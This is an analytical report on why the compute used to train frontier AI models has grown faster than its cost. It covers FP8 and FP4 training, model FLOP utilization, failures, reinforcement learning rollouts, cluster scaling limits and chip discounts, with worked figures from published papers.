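The reported cost is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2. It leaves out earlier research and experiments. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or $5.3 million, and the model had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. That makes it possible to compare the run with GPT-4's, using the rental cost worked out earlier:

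| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 times less |
| Cost at rental prices | $85 million | $5.3 million | 16 times less |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 times more |

DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion). This reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance but doesn't change the cost of each FLOP.

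The 2.5-fold advantage in FLOP per dollar does not show a clear effect of FP8 either. An H800 has 3.2 times the 16-bit peak of GPT-4's A100 chips and cost a third more per hour, which alone accounts for a factor of 2.4. Both runs achieved about a third of their chips' 16-bit peak. FP8 may have compensated for the H800's slower links between chips, across which a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data. DeepSeek also saved time with DualPipe, a scheduling method that overlaps communication with computation, and reduced the demands on memory and links by storing and sending intermediate results in FP8.

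DeepSeek did not publish how long a BF16 run would have taken. If FP8 sped up training by a factor of 1.33, as in Nvidia's tests on a different chip, pretraining in BF16 would have cost about $7.1 million. At the theoretical maximum speedup of 2, it would have cost $10.7 million. Either way, DeepSeek-V3 would have been many times cheaper than GPT-4.

### Training in 4 bits

FP4 can represent so few values that training with it needs more precautions than training with FP8. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a recipe tested by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. In NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, and each matrix also has an FP32 scale factor. The recipe keeps about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network, because training failed when all of them used FP4.

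Two other techniques control rounding errors. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest values at random, with the odds set so that the average equals the original value. It rounds 2.3 to 3 in 30% of cases and to 2 in the rest, so the errors cancel over many steps, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 2. The Hadamard transform mixes values in groups of 16, which spreads an outlier over its whole group. Both matrices in a multiplication get the same transform, and the transforms cancel in the result.

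The FP4 model's final loss was slightly more than 1.5% above that of an FP8 version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 version 62.62%. The FP4 model did worse on coding tests, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects the gap is noise.

The largest published FP4 training run is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. It used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of GPT-4's training compute and about 2% of Grok 3's. To check the effect of FP4, Nvidia copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy on 74 billion more tokens in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap below 0.4% between the FP4 model and these copies. A full run in BF16 might have shown a larger gap, since most of each copy's training was in FP4.

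The run broke down twice. The first failure came after about 8 trillion tokens, because Nvidia had begun adding up the last layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication, and rounding lost small contributions. Going back to FP32 fixed it. The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. A copy of the run switched entirely to BF16 failed in the same way, so the problem probably didn't persist because of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia returned to an earlier point, began reducing the size of weight updates sooner than planned, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

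*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several training recipes under the same conditions and combined the best parts of each. Even with the improved recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely in FP4 failed after 300 billion tokens. The recipes' ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Short tests can therefore rule out a disastrous recipe but cannot identify the best one for a long run.

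| Source | Model | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | BF16 copies | under 0.4% |
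| Hu, standard software | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% |
| Hu, custom software | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 2.11% |

Nvidia's staff wrote or co-wrote the sources for all but the last two rows, and Nvidia sells the chips that make FP4 training possible. However, the recipes are public, and Hu's result with the standard software is in the same range.

Researchers outside Nvidia have found more problems, even with 8-bit formats. For *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) trained almost a thousand small language models with formats in which 32 numbers share a scale factor. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats they tested, especially when larger models trained for longer.

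They traced much of the problem to the weights of the normalization layers, which cluster tightly around 1. The shared factor has to be a power of two. For a block whose largest weight is 0.98, the format multiplies every weight by 512, which turns 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 into 471, 486 and 502. All three exceed 448, the largest FP8 number, so the chip stores each as 448, and all three come back as 0.875.

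Anand and Su restored stability either by keeping the intermediate results in BF16 or by using FP8 only for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Both fixes lose most of the speedup. FP8 matrix units need both inputs in FP8, so they can't multiply intermediate results kept in BF16. Using FP8 only for the forward pass speeds up just one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer. If those multiplications take up half of the training time, running a third of them twice as fast speeds up training by only 9%.

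The successful large runs are consistent with these findings, because DeepSeek and Nvidia both kept normalization in higher precision, which avoids this failure. But their recipes took considerable work to develop, so the savings from small formats are not automatic.

### How much of the gap comes from formats

Format changes are easy to count twice. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit price-performance grew 41% a year, a rate that already includes format changes. Adding an eightfold format gain over eight years would raise it to 83% a year, more than the gap between compute growth and cost growth.

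A safer method follows the same line of chips from the old format to the new one. A P100 running at 32 bits provided about 1.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2016. An H100 running at 16 bits provided 33 billion in 2022, about 20 times as much. The table splits that gain into parts and spreads each over the eight years covered by the cost data, from late 2015 to the end of 2023:

| Cause | Factor | OOM per year | Share of a gap of 1.75 | Share of a gap of 1.5 |
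|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit speed per dollar | 1.3× | 0.015 | 6% | 9% |
| Matrix units | 7.5× | 0.109 | 45% | 62% |
| Halving the length of numbers | 2× | 0.038 | 15% | 21% |
| Total | 20× | 0.162 | 67% | 92% |

Lower-precision numbers alone explain at most about a fifth of the gap between the growth in training compute and the growth in cost, but together with tensor cores, the matrix units that depend on them, they explain well over half. Ordinary 32-bit speed per dollar hardly improved in this line of chips, because Nvidia devoted the extra transistors largely to tensor cores.

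These shares are probably too high. Few frontier models released before 2024 were trained on H100s, and some early ones already used 16-bit numbers, particularly those trained on Google's TPUs. A trend that starts in 2018 would also include much less of the gain, because the move to 16 bits was well under way at the frontier by then.

### Whether all FLOP are equal

Epoch AI gives every operation equal weight when it counts training compute. If it weighted operations by their number of bits, as it does for chips sold, an FP4 operation would count a quarter as much as a BF16 operation. Switching to a lower-precision format would then not increase compute per dollar, except in cases like the GB300.

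Counting operations equally at every precision is a better measure of what a training run accomplishes than weighting them by their bits. The number of operations depends on the model's size and the amount of data, and a model trained in FP4 ends up almost as good as one trained in BF16. Weighting by bits would imply that Nemotron 3 Ultra received only a little more than a quarter of the training it would have received in BF16, which its results clearly contradict.

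The slightly higher loss from lower-precision training offsets part of the speed-up. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, a plausible rate for language models. A loss gap of 0.4% is then equivalent to having 8% less compute, and a gap of 2.11% to having 37% less. Hu's custom software ran 1.98 times as fast as BF16, but adjusting for its 2.11% loss gap reduces the speed-up to about 1.25. For the standard software with a few layers in BF16, the same adjustment reduces the speed-up from 1.44 to about 1.19. This correction depends heavily on the assumed rate, and it may be too large because scores on practical tests often change less than the loss does.

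### How many halvings remain

Below 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. A 2-bit format can represent at most four values. Narang and colleagues review early attempts to train image models with one or a few bits. Larger models lost accuracy, even though most of these attempts kept the gradients in full precision.

The savings from a 2-bit format would also be smaller. In NVFP4, the shared scale factors bring the length to 4.5 bits per number, and a 2-bit format with the same scale factors would need 2.5. Shorter numbers don't always make a chip faster either. Blackwell's 6-bit formats, for example, are no faster than FP8. If 2-bit arithmetic doubled the peak speed again, and matrix multiplications took half the time in BF16, the overall speedup over BF16 would rise from 1.6 times to 1.78 times, an improvement of 11%.

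Most of the remaining gain would therefore come from moving to formats that current chips already support. At the speeds Nvidia measured, a developer that still trains in BF16 could get about 60% more computation from the same chips by switching to FP4. One that already trains in FP8 would gain about 20%.

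## How much of a chip's peak speed training uses

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic circuits are busy in every clock cycle. During training they are often idle while the chip waits for data, for other chips, or for a crashed job to restart. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, has mostly been between 20% and 55% for large language models.

The standard measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

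MFU = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × training time in seconds)

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, describe software that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to train models on more than 10,000 chips. In one test, 12,288 A100s trained a 175-billion-parameter model at a speed that would get through 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
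|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed achieved | 3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (1.75 × 86,400 seconds) | 2.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed of the cluster | 12,288 × 312 trillion | 3.83 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| MFU | 2.08 ÷ 3.83 | 54% |

ByteDance's own figure is 55.2%, probably because it also counts operations in attention, which the factor of 6 leaves out. The choice of which operations to count can make a bigger difference than this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives an MFU of 43.7% when counting attention as if it compared every word with every other, and 38.9% when counting only comparisons with earlier words, which are all the model needs.

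### Recomputed work and lost time

MFU counts only the operations that the model's design requires, but chips often do more. To calculate gradients, a chip needs the intermediate results from the forward pass. If these don't fit in memory, the chip discards them and computes them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic in a training step from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, without improving the model. Hardware FLOP utilization includes the repeated work, so it can be a third higher than MFU for the same run.

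Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reached 52% of peak speed on 3,072 A100s. That figure counts recomputation, which MFU excludes, so the MFU was about 39%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter image and video model trained on 256 GB200s. Counting recomputed work raised its utilization from 26% to 33%, close to the 34% that the chips' own counters recorded.

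The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen is yet another measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this number can stay high when the chip is only moving data, even though MFU drops.

MFU also says nothing about the hours when the cluster makes no progress. Goodput, the share of total time spent on training steps that end up in the finished model, measures that loss. The developer Reflection published both figures for the pretraining of Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

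| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| MFU at steady speed | 21% |
| MFU including slow periods after restarts | 18% |
| Goodput | 77% |
| Utilization over the whole run | 18% × 77% = 14% |

A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 21.9 days, its 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, so the run used about 13% of the peak. This lower figure determines FLOP per dollar, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one.

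Published costs can leave out the time lost to failures. At steady speed, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's published cost is based on almost the same number, 2.664 million chip-hours, which leaves no time for failures. The company probably calculated the hours from the steady speed instead of recording how long the cluster was in use.

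### Where the speed goes

**Memory.** An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to move one 16-bit number to or from its main memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number hundreds of times, so they can keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Normalization and other simple steps use each number only a few times, so the circuits are mostly idle while data moves.

The main remedy is to fuse several steps into one program, or kernel, so that intermediate results stay on the chip between steps. This especially helps attention, which compares many pairs of words and produces a very large table of scores. A fused kernel called FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks and never writes the whole table to main memory.

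**Communication.** A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains on different examples, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of each step.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so developers usually keep it within one server or rack. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning jobs to random machines in a 512-chip cluster can make training two to three times slower. Developers also overlap communication with arithmetic. For example, ByteDance's software cuts a large multiplication into pieces and sends each finished piece while the chip computes the next.

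A chip can overlap communication with computation only if it has processors free to handle the communication. Reflection found that its normalization kernel left too few free, so messages had to wait. Replacing the kernel shortened each training step by 10%.

**Idle pipeline stages.** Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. At the start of a step the later stages have nothing to do, and at the end the earlier ones run out of work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models, gives the size of this "bubble":

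idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (slices per chip × small batches per step)

Splitting the examples into more small batches shrinks the bubble. Giving each chip several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block also shrinks it. Narayanan and colleagues increased training speed by at least 10% with this layout.

Meta used 16 stages for its 405-billion-parameter model. On 8,192 chips, each copy of the model processed 32 sequences per step. If each copy processed its sequences one at a time and each chip held eight slices, the bubble was 15 ÷ (8 × 32), or 6% of working time. Meta then doubled the number of chips without enlarging the total batch, which left 16 sequences per copy and a bubble of 12%. That would lower an MFU of 43% to 41%, which matches the drop Meta measured. In DeepSeek-V3's training, the bubble took about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

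ByteDance tested its remedies one after another on 256 chips:

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Megatron-LM software | 47.7% | |
| Computing attention and the next block of the layer in parallel | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Limiting attention to nearby words | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 59.5% | 6.2 |
| Faster kernels, including FlashAttention-2 | 61.2% | 1.7 |
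| Better data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Tripling the batch size | 65.3% | 3.0 |

Together these changes make training 1.37 times as fast. The gain from kernels looks small partly because the existing software already had good ones for matrix multiplication.

**Failures and restarts.** All the chips in a run work in step, so one fault usually stops the whole job. The developer then has to find the fault and restart from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), losing any work done since. Meta's 405-billion-parameter run stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Over 90% of the time still went to useful training, so the run lost at most 17 minutes per interruption on average.

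Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. Restarting typically took about 10 minutes, but the cluster then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before fully recovering. Reflection adjusted fault detection and checkpoint frequency, and goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps.

Results elsewhere vary even more. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU but took 57. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% effective training time for a ByteDance system that ran on 9,600 chips for three months.

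### Utilization since 2020

Few developers report MFU, but published details are sometimes enough to calculate it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, based on the speed and power that OpenAI measured on V100 chips. If each chip drew 330 watts and data center overhead added 10% to that, training took 3.5 million chip-hours. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged 25 trillion FLOP/s, a fifth of its peak.

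For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the same source gives 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives a training time of 920 hours. Gopher trained on 4,096 TPU v3 chips with a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s each, so it used 33% of their peak speed. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, trained on 366 billion tokens in 1.08 million A100-hours, which works out to 32%.

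| Model | Published | Chips | MFU | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 20% | calculated from energy use |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 33% | calculated from training time |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | reported |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100 | 32% | calculated from chip-hours |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49.5% | reported |
| MegaScale test | 2024 | 12,288 A100 | 55% | reported |
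| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% | reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 39% | reported, against the 16-bit peak |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | reported |

The PaLM figure comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and the LLaMA figure from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). The calculated figures for Gopher and BLOOM may include time lost to interruptions, which would make them slightly low compared with the others.

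A trend line through the first eight rows rises by a factor of about 1.16 a year. That factor falls to 1.06 without GPT-3, and to 1.01 with all eight rows plus Beam. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 a year, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.2, is therefore plausible for the years up to 2024, but it depends heavily on low figures from the earliest models. Nearly all of the rise in the table came before 2023.

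Beam alone is weak evidence of a decline at the frontier. It used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more experience with large clusters. But they don't publish their utilization, so outsiders can't tell how much better they do.

### How much growth remains

Utilization can't exceed 100%, whereas price-performance has no such fixed ceiling. A rise from 20 to 45% multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2.25 once, which is only 11% a year when averaged over eight years. Starting from Llama 3.1's 41%, the remaining gains are:

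| Target | Gain | Time at 1.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, MegaScale on 12,288 chips | 1.3× | 3 years |
| 65%, MegaScale on 256 chips | 1.6× | 5 years |
| 100%, every circuit always busy | 2.4× | 9 years |

The last row can't be reached, because chips always have to wait for some data. The 65% is probably optimistic for a frontier run, because ByteDance achieved it with a small cluster and a model of conventional design. Even that 1.6-fold gain is no more than better chips provide in about a year and a half. A developer at Beam's level has more to gain, but would mostly be catching up with what others achieved in 2022.

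### Faster chips and sparser models

New chips are harder to keep busy because their arithmetic has improved faster than their memory:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, relative to V100 | Memory bandwidth, relative to V100 | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 278 |
| A100 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 401 |
| H100 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 591 |

These figures come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). An operation that reused each number 400 times could just about keep an A100 busy, but would leave an H100 idle a third of the time.

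Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, so each group of weights processes fewer tokens. The chips must also send every token to the experts that will process it. This is probably one reason for Beam's low MFU.

Training on longer sequences lowered Beam's utilization further, to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. But Reflection doesn't count the computation used for attention. Attention was only 2% of the work in ordinary pretraining, but its share grows with sequence length, so the 7.7% figure understates how much of their peak speed the chips reached.

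Shorter number formats can lower MFU on paper without slowing anything down. DeepSeek-V3 did most of its arithmetic in FP8, but its 39% is measured against the 16-bit peak. Against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, it would be 19%. The difference is larger still in Hu's experiments on GB200 chips:

| Format and software | Share of the 16-bit peak | Share of the format's own peak |
|---|---|---|
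| BF16 | 44% | 44% |
| FP4, Nvidia's standard software | 64% | 16% |
| FP4, Hu's fastest version | 88% | 22% |

The fastest version could even pass 100% of the 16-bit peak with further improvement. The choice of peak doesn't change FLOP per dollar.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. For Beam, about 80% of the job's resources were chips that generated answers.

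Generation makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity because a model writes one token at a time. In pretraining, the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. To write the next token of a single answer, the chip has to read every active weight, but it uses each one for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 could perform 590 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so it would run at 0.3% of its peak speed.

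Writing about 300 answers at once would in principle use the chip's full computing speed, but the chip also has to reread stored results for the earlier part of each answer, and these differ for every answer. *SortedRL* (2026) therefore identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

Answers also vary widely in length. As the short ones finish, each reading of the weights serves fewer answers, and eventually most chips are idle. In the workloads studied in *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer answers took 30 to 80% of generation time, with at most one active answer for every two chips. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that waiting for the slowest machine wasted half of chip time in one case. Doubling the number of chips for generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, because extra chips don't help a long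 answer finish sooner.

Developers can recover some of this time. Reflection ran generation and training at the same time, so neither had to wait for the other to finish. *CTRL* (2026) runs both on the same chips, since generation mainly needs memory bandwidth and training mainly needs arithmetic. *BatchGen* spreads the last long answers over idle chips, which shortens generation by 5 to 10%.

The effect on overall utilization depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. Beam's pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours, and its main reinforcement learning run took more than twice as many, 7.1 million (about 10,500 chips for four weeks). Reflection considers this one of the largest such runs by any developer of open models, so Beam may not be typical.

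Suppose that pretraining runs at 40% utilization and reinforcement learning at 10%. If reinforcement learning grows from nothing to a third of all chip-hours over three years, average utilization falls to 30%. That is a decline of about 9% a year, enough to cancel a 1.1-fold annual improvement from better software. This calculation counts the operations used to write answers as training compute. Estimates that leave them out would show a steeper fall in FLOP per dollar.

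### Limits on larger clusters

Adding chips to a run lowers utilization even when nothing breaks. With the same model and batch size, MegaScale's MFU fell from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288, and the MFU of the older Megatron-LM software fell from 48.7% to 41.2%. Each chip does less of the work, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange with other chips.

Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but they help only up to a point. Training improves a model in successive steps, and beyond a certain batch size, extra examples hardly make a step more accurate, so a developer can't replace many small steps with a few very large ones.

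Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation of these constraints and used it to find the largest efficient three-month run. They define the limit as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Chip | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

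The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic is about three times as fast, while the links between servers are only twice as fast.

Grok 3, from early 2025, used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing at Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ in the second half of 2027. Newer hardware may postpone the problem, since the simulation assumes servers of eight chips, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72 with fast links. If such links joined every H100 in a cluster, the limit for ordinary models would rise to 4 × 10²⁹. A more optimistic assumption about how fast batch sizes can grow raises the limit even more, to 3 × 10³³.

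Delays that more chips cannot shorten also set an absolute limit on the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that one matrix multiplication, with its communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these in sequence for each training step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and at most about 2 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per step and the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cost would probably limit training first, because even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

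The simulation ignores failures, which also become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) reports an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-chip job at Meta and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's 16,000 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large as Llama 3's would stop about every 16 minutes. Recovery would have to be ten times as fast to keep the share of training time lost to failures from growing.

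Beyond the efficient range, as long as bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so using ten times as many chips would cut utilization by about half. If the number of chips kept growing by a factor of 1.69 a year, as it has for frontier models since 2018, utilization would fall by 12 to 16% a year.

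## Discounts and in-house chips

The last quantity in the formula for the gap is the cost of a chip-hour. Better chips affect it through their price, but it also depends on who buys the chips and on what terms. A developer can pay less than the list price in three ways:

| Way of paying less | Who gives up the money | Effect on the estimated cost growth of 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase or rental price | The chip seller or cloud provider | None |
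| Favorable rate from a cloud provider that is also an investor | The cloud provider, which hopes to earn it back on its shares | None |
| Chip designed in-house | Nvidia, which loses a sale | Included for Google's TPUs |

The last column follows from how Cottier and colleagues estimate costs. They use one price for each type of GPU, whoever bought it, so their figures don't include discounts for particular buyers. If such discounts have grown, developers' actual costs have risen more slowly than 2.4 times a year, and the gap between cost growth and compute growth is wider than estimated. Google's TPUs are the exception, because the researchers value them at their estimated cost to Google.

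Discounts slow cost growth only while they deepen or spread, and they would have to deepen a great deal to matter much. To explain the whole gap of 1.75x per year over eight years, they would have to rise from zero to 99% off the list price. Explaining even a tenth of the gap (in orders of magnitude) would require them to rise from zero to 36%.

### Negotiated prices

Large buyers pay less than the listed price for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI collected reported prices and found that public listings for H100 servers stayed at around $35,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis put the price of a complete server at about $34,000 per chip in 2023, but by 2025 it estimated that the largest cloud companies were paying only $23,700, about a third less than the public listings.

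Most of this discount appeared as the H100 got older. Cottier and colleagues already assume in their cost estimates that a chip loses 28% of its value each year, or 48% over two years, which is more than the 30% drop in what the largest buyers paid.

Discounts on newer chips look smaller. For a rack of 72 GB200s, SemiAnalysis gives a range of $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the type of cloud company, a difference of 9%. The laboratory that bought the Summit supercomputer reportedly got its V100s at close to half price, so large discounts aren't new. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that discounts vary with the age of the chip and the buyer's bargaining power, and haven't grown much between generations.

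Rental prices are negotiable too, and Cottier and colleagues try to allow for this by using the three-year commitment price. But they apply the same rule to every year, so if the largest developers negotiated better rates in 2023 than in 2016, the estimates would not reflect it.

### Cost growth without TPUs

The strongest evidence that cheap chips widened the gap comes from leaving out models trained on TPUs. In the study by Cottier and colleagues, excluding them raises estimated cost growth from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year (90% interval 2.4 to 3.7), based on the remaining 22 models. The paper's text gives 2.9 instead of 3.0, but the difference from 2.4 is statistically significant either way.

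If compute still grew 4.2 times a year, the gap would shrink from 1.75 to 1.4:

0.48 − 0.38 = 0.10 OOM per year

That is 40% of the headline gap of 0.24, or about a third if the correct figure is 2.9. On this reading, Google's chips would be the second most important cause of the gap, after faster chips.

However, the calculation removes Google's models from the cost trend but leaves them in the compute trend. If compute grew at a different rate among the models trained on GPUs, the gap didn't shrink to 1.4.

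Rental prices give one reason to doubt the 40% figure. When calculated from rental prices, costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Rental prices for TPUs include Google's profit, so they remove much of the advantage of making chips in-house. If that advantage were slowing cost growth, the rental estimate should have been closer to 3.0. The two estimates use slightly different samples, but the difference is too small to remove the doubt.

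A more direct test uses models for which Epoch AI publishes both compute and cost. Its table has 51 models up to the end of 2023. Fitting trend lines to different subsets gives:

| Models | Number | Compute growth per year | Cost growth per year | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 4.5× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | 49 | 4.4× | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| Without any TPU-trained models | 28 | 4.1× | 2.7× | 1.5× |
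| Without any Google or DeepMind models | 24 | 4.6× | 3.3× | 1.4× |

Epoch's table doesn't list the chips, so the third row relies on public information about each model's hardware.

Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which relied on early TPUs, raises cost growth from 2.4 to 2.7. Removing the other 21 TPU-trained models makes no further difference. Much of the change that Cottier and colleagues found may therefore come from two unusual models from 2017 rather than from Google's access to cheap chips.

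Leaving out all of Google's and DeepMind's models has a larger effect on cost growth, but it also raises compute growth, to a factor of 4.6 per year. Only one of the remaining models is from before 2018, so their trend covers a shorter period.

If the AlphaGo systems are excluded, TPUs account for between a tenth and a quarter of the growth in FLOP per dollar up to 2023. Adding models from 2024 and 2025 lowers this estimated share further. FLOP per dollar then grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year with or without the TPU-trained models.

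The reason is that TPUs neither got much cheaper relative to GPUs nor spread steadily. The next table covers the models in Epoch's data from 2019 on and gives the median FLOP per dollar for each kind of chip:

| Period | Trained on TPUs | FLOP per dollar, TPUs | FLOP per dollar, GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 8 of 17 models | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 |
| 2021–2022 | 11 of 18 | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 |
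| 2023–2025 | 3 of 15 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 |

TPUs offered more computation per dollar throughout, but their advantage shrank as GPUs improved. Their share of the models rose until 2022 and then fell, probably mainly because Google, which still trains its models on TPUs, publishes too little for outsiders to estimate what most of its recent ones cost.

### What a TPU costs Google

All of these results depend on a price that nobody outside Google and its suppliers knows. The low and high estimates that Cottier and colleagues average both start from a GPU and adjust for speed and date:

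TPU cost = GPU cost × (TPU speed ÷ GPU speed) × date adjustment

The low estimate for the TPU v4 starts with the H100, whose share of a complete cluster costs about $8,665 to manufacture. Multiplying that by 0.28, because the TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, and by 1.48, because it came out earlier, when computing power was more expensive, gives about $3,600. Subtracting the cost of the rest of the server leaves $2,200 for the chip. The high estimate, based on the market prices of similar GPUs, is $12,100.

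The low figure omits research and development, and the high one includes a GPU seller's profit, so the true cost to Google probably lies between them. The geometric mean is a reasonable single estimate, but there is no evidence that the true cost is close to it.

| | TPU v1 | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Manufacturing cost | $2,700 | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,200 |
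| Price of an equivalent GPU | $11,300 | $9,800 | $10,700 | $12,100 |
| Geometric mean | $5,500 | $5,100 | $5,300 | $5,200 |
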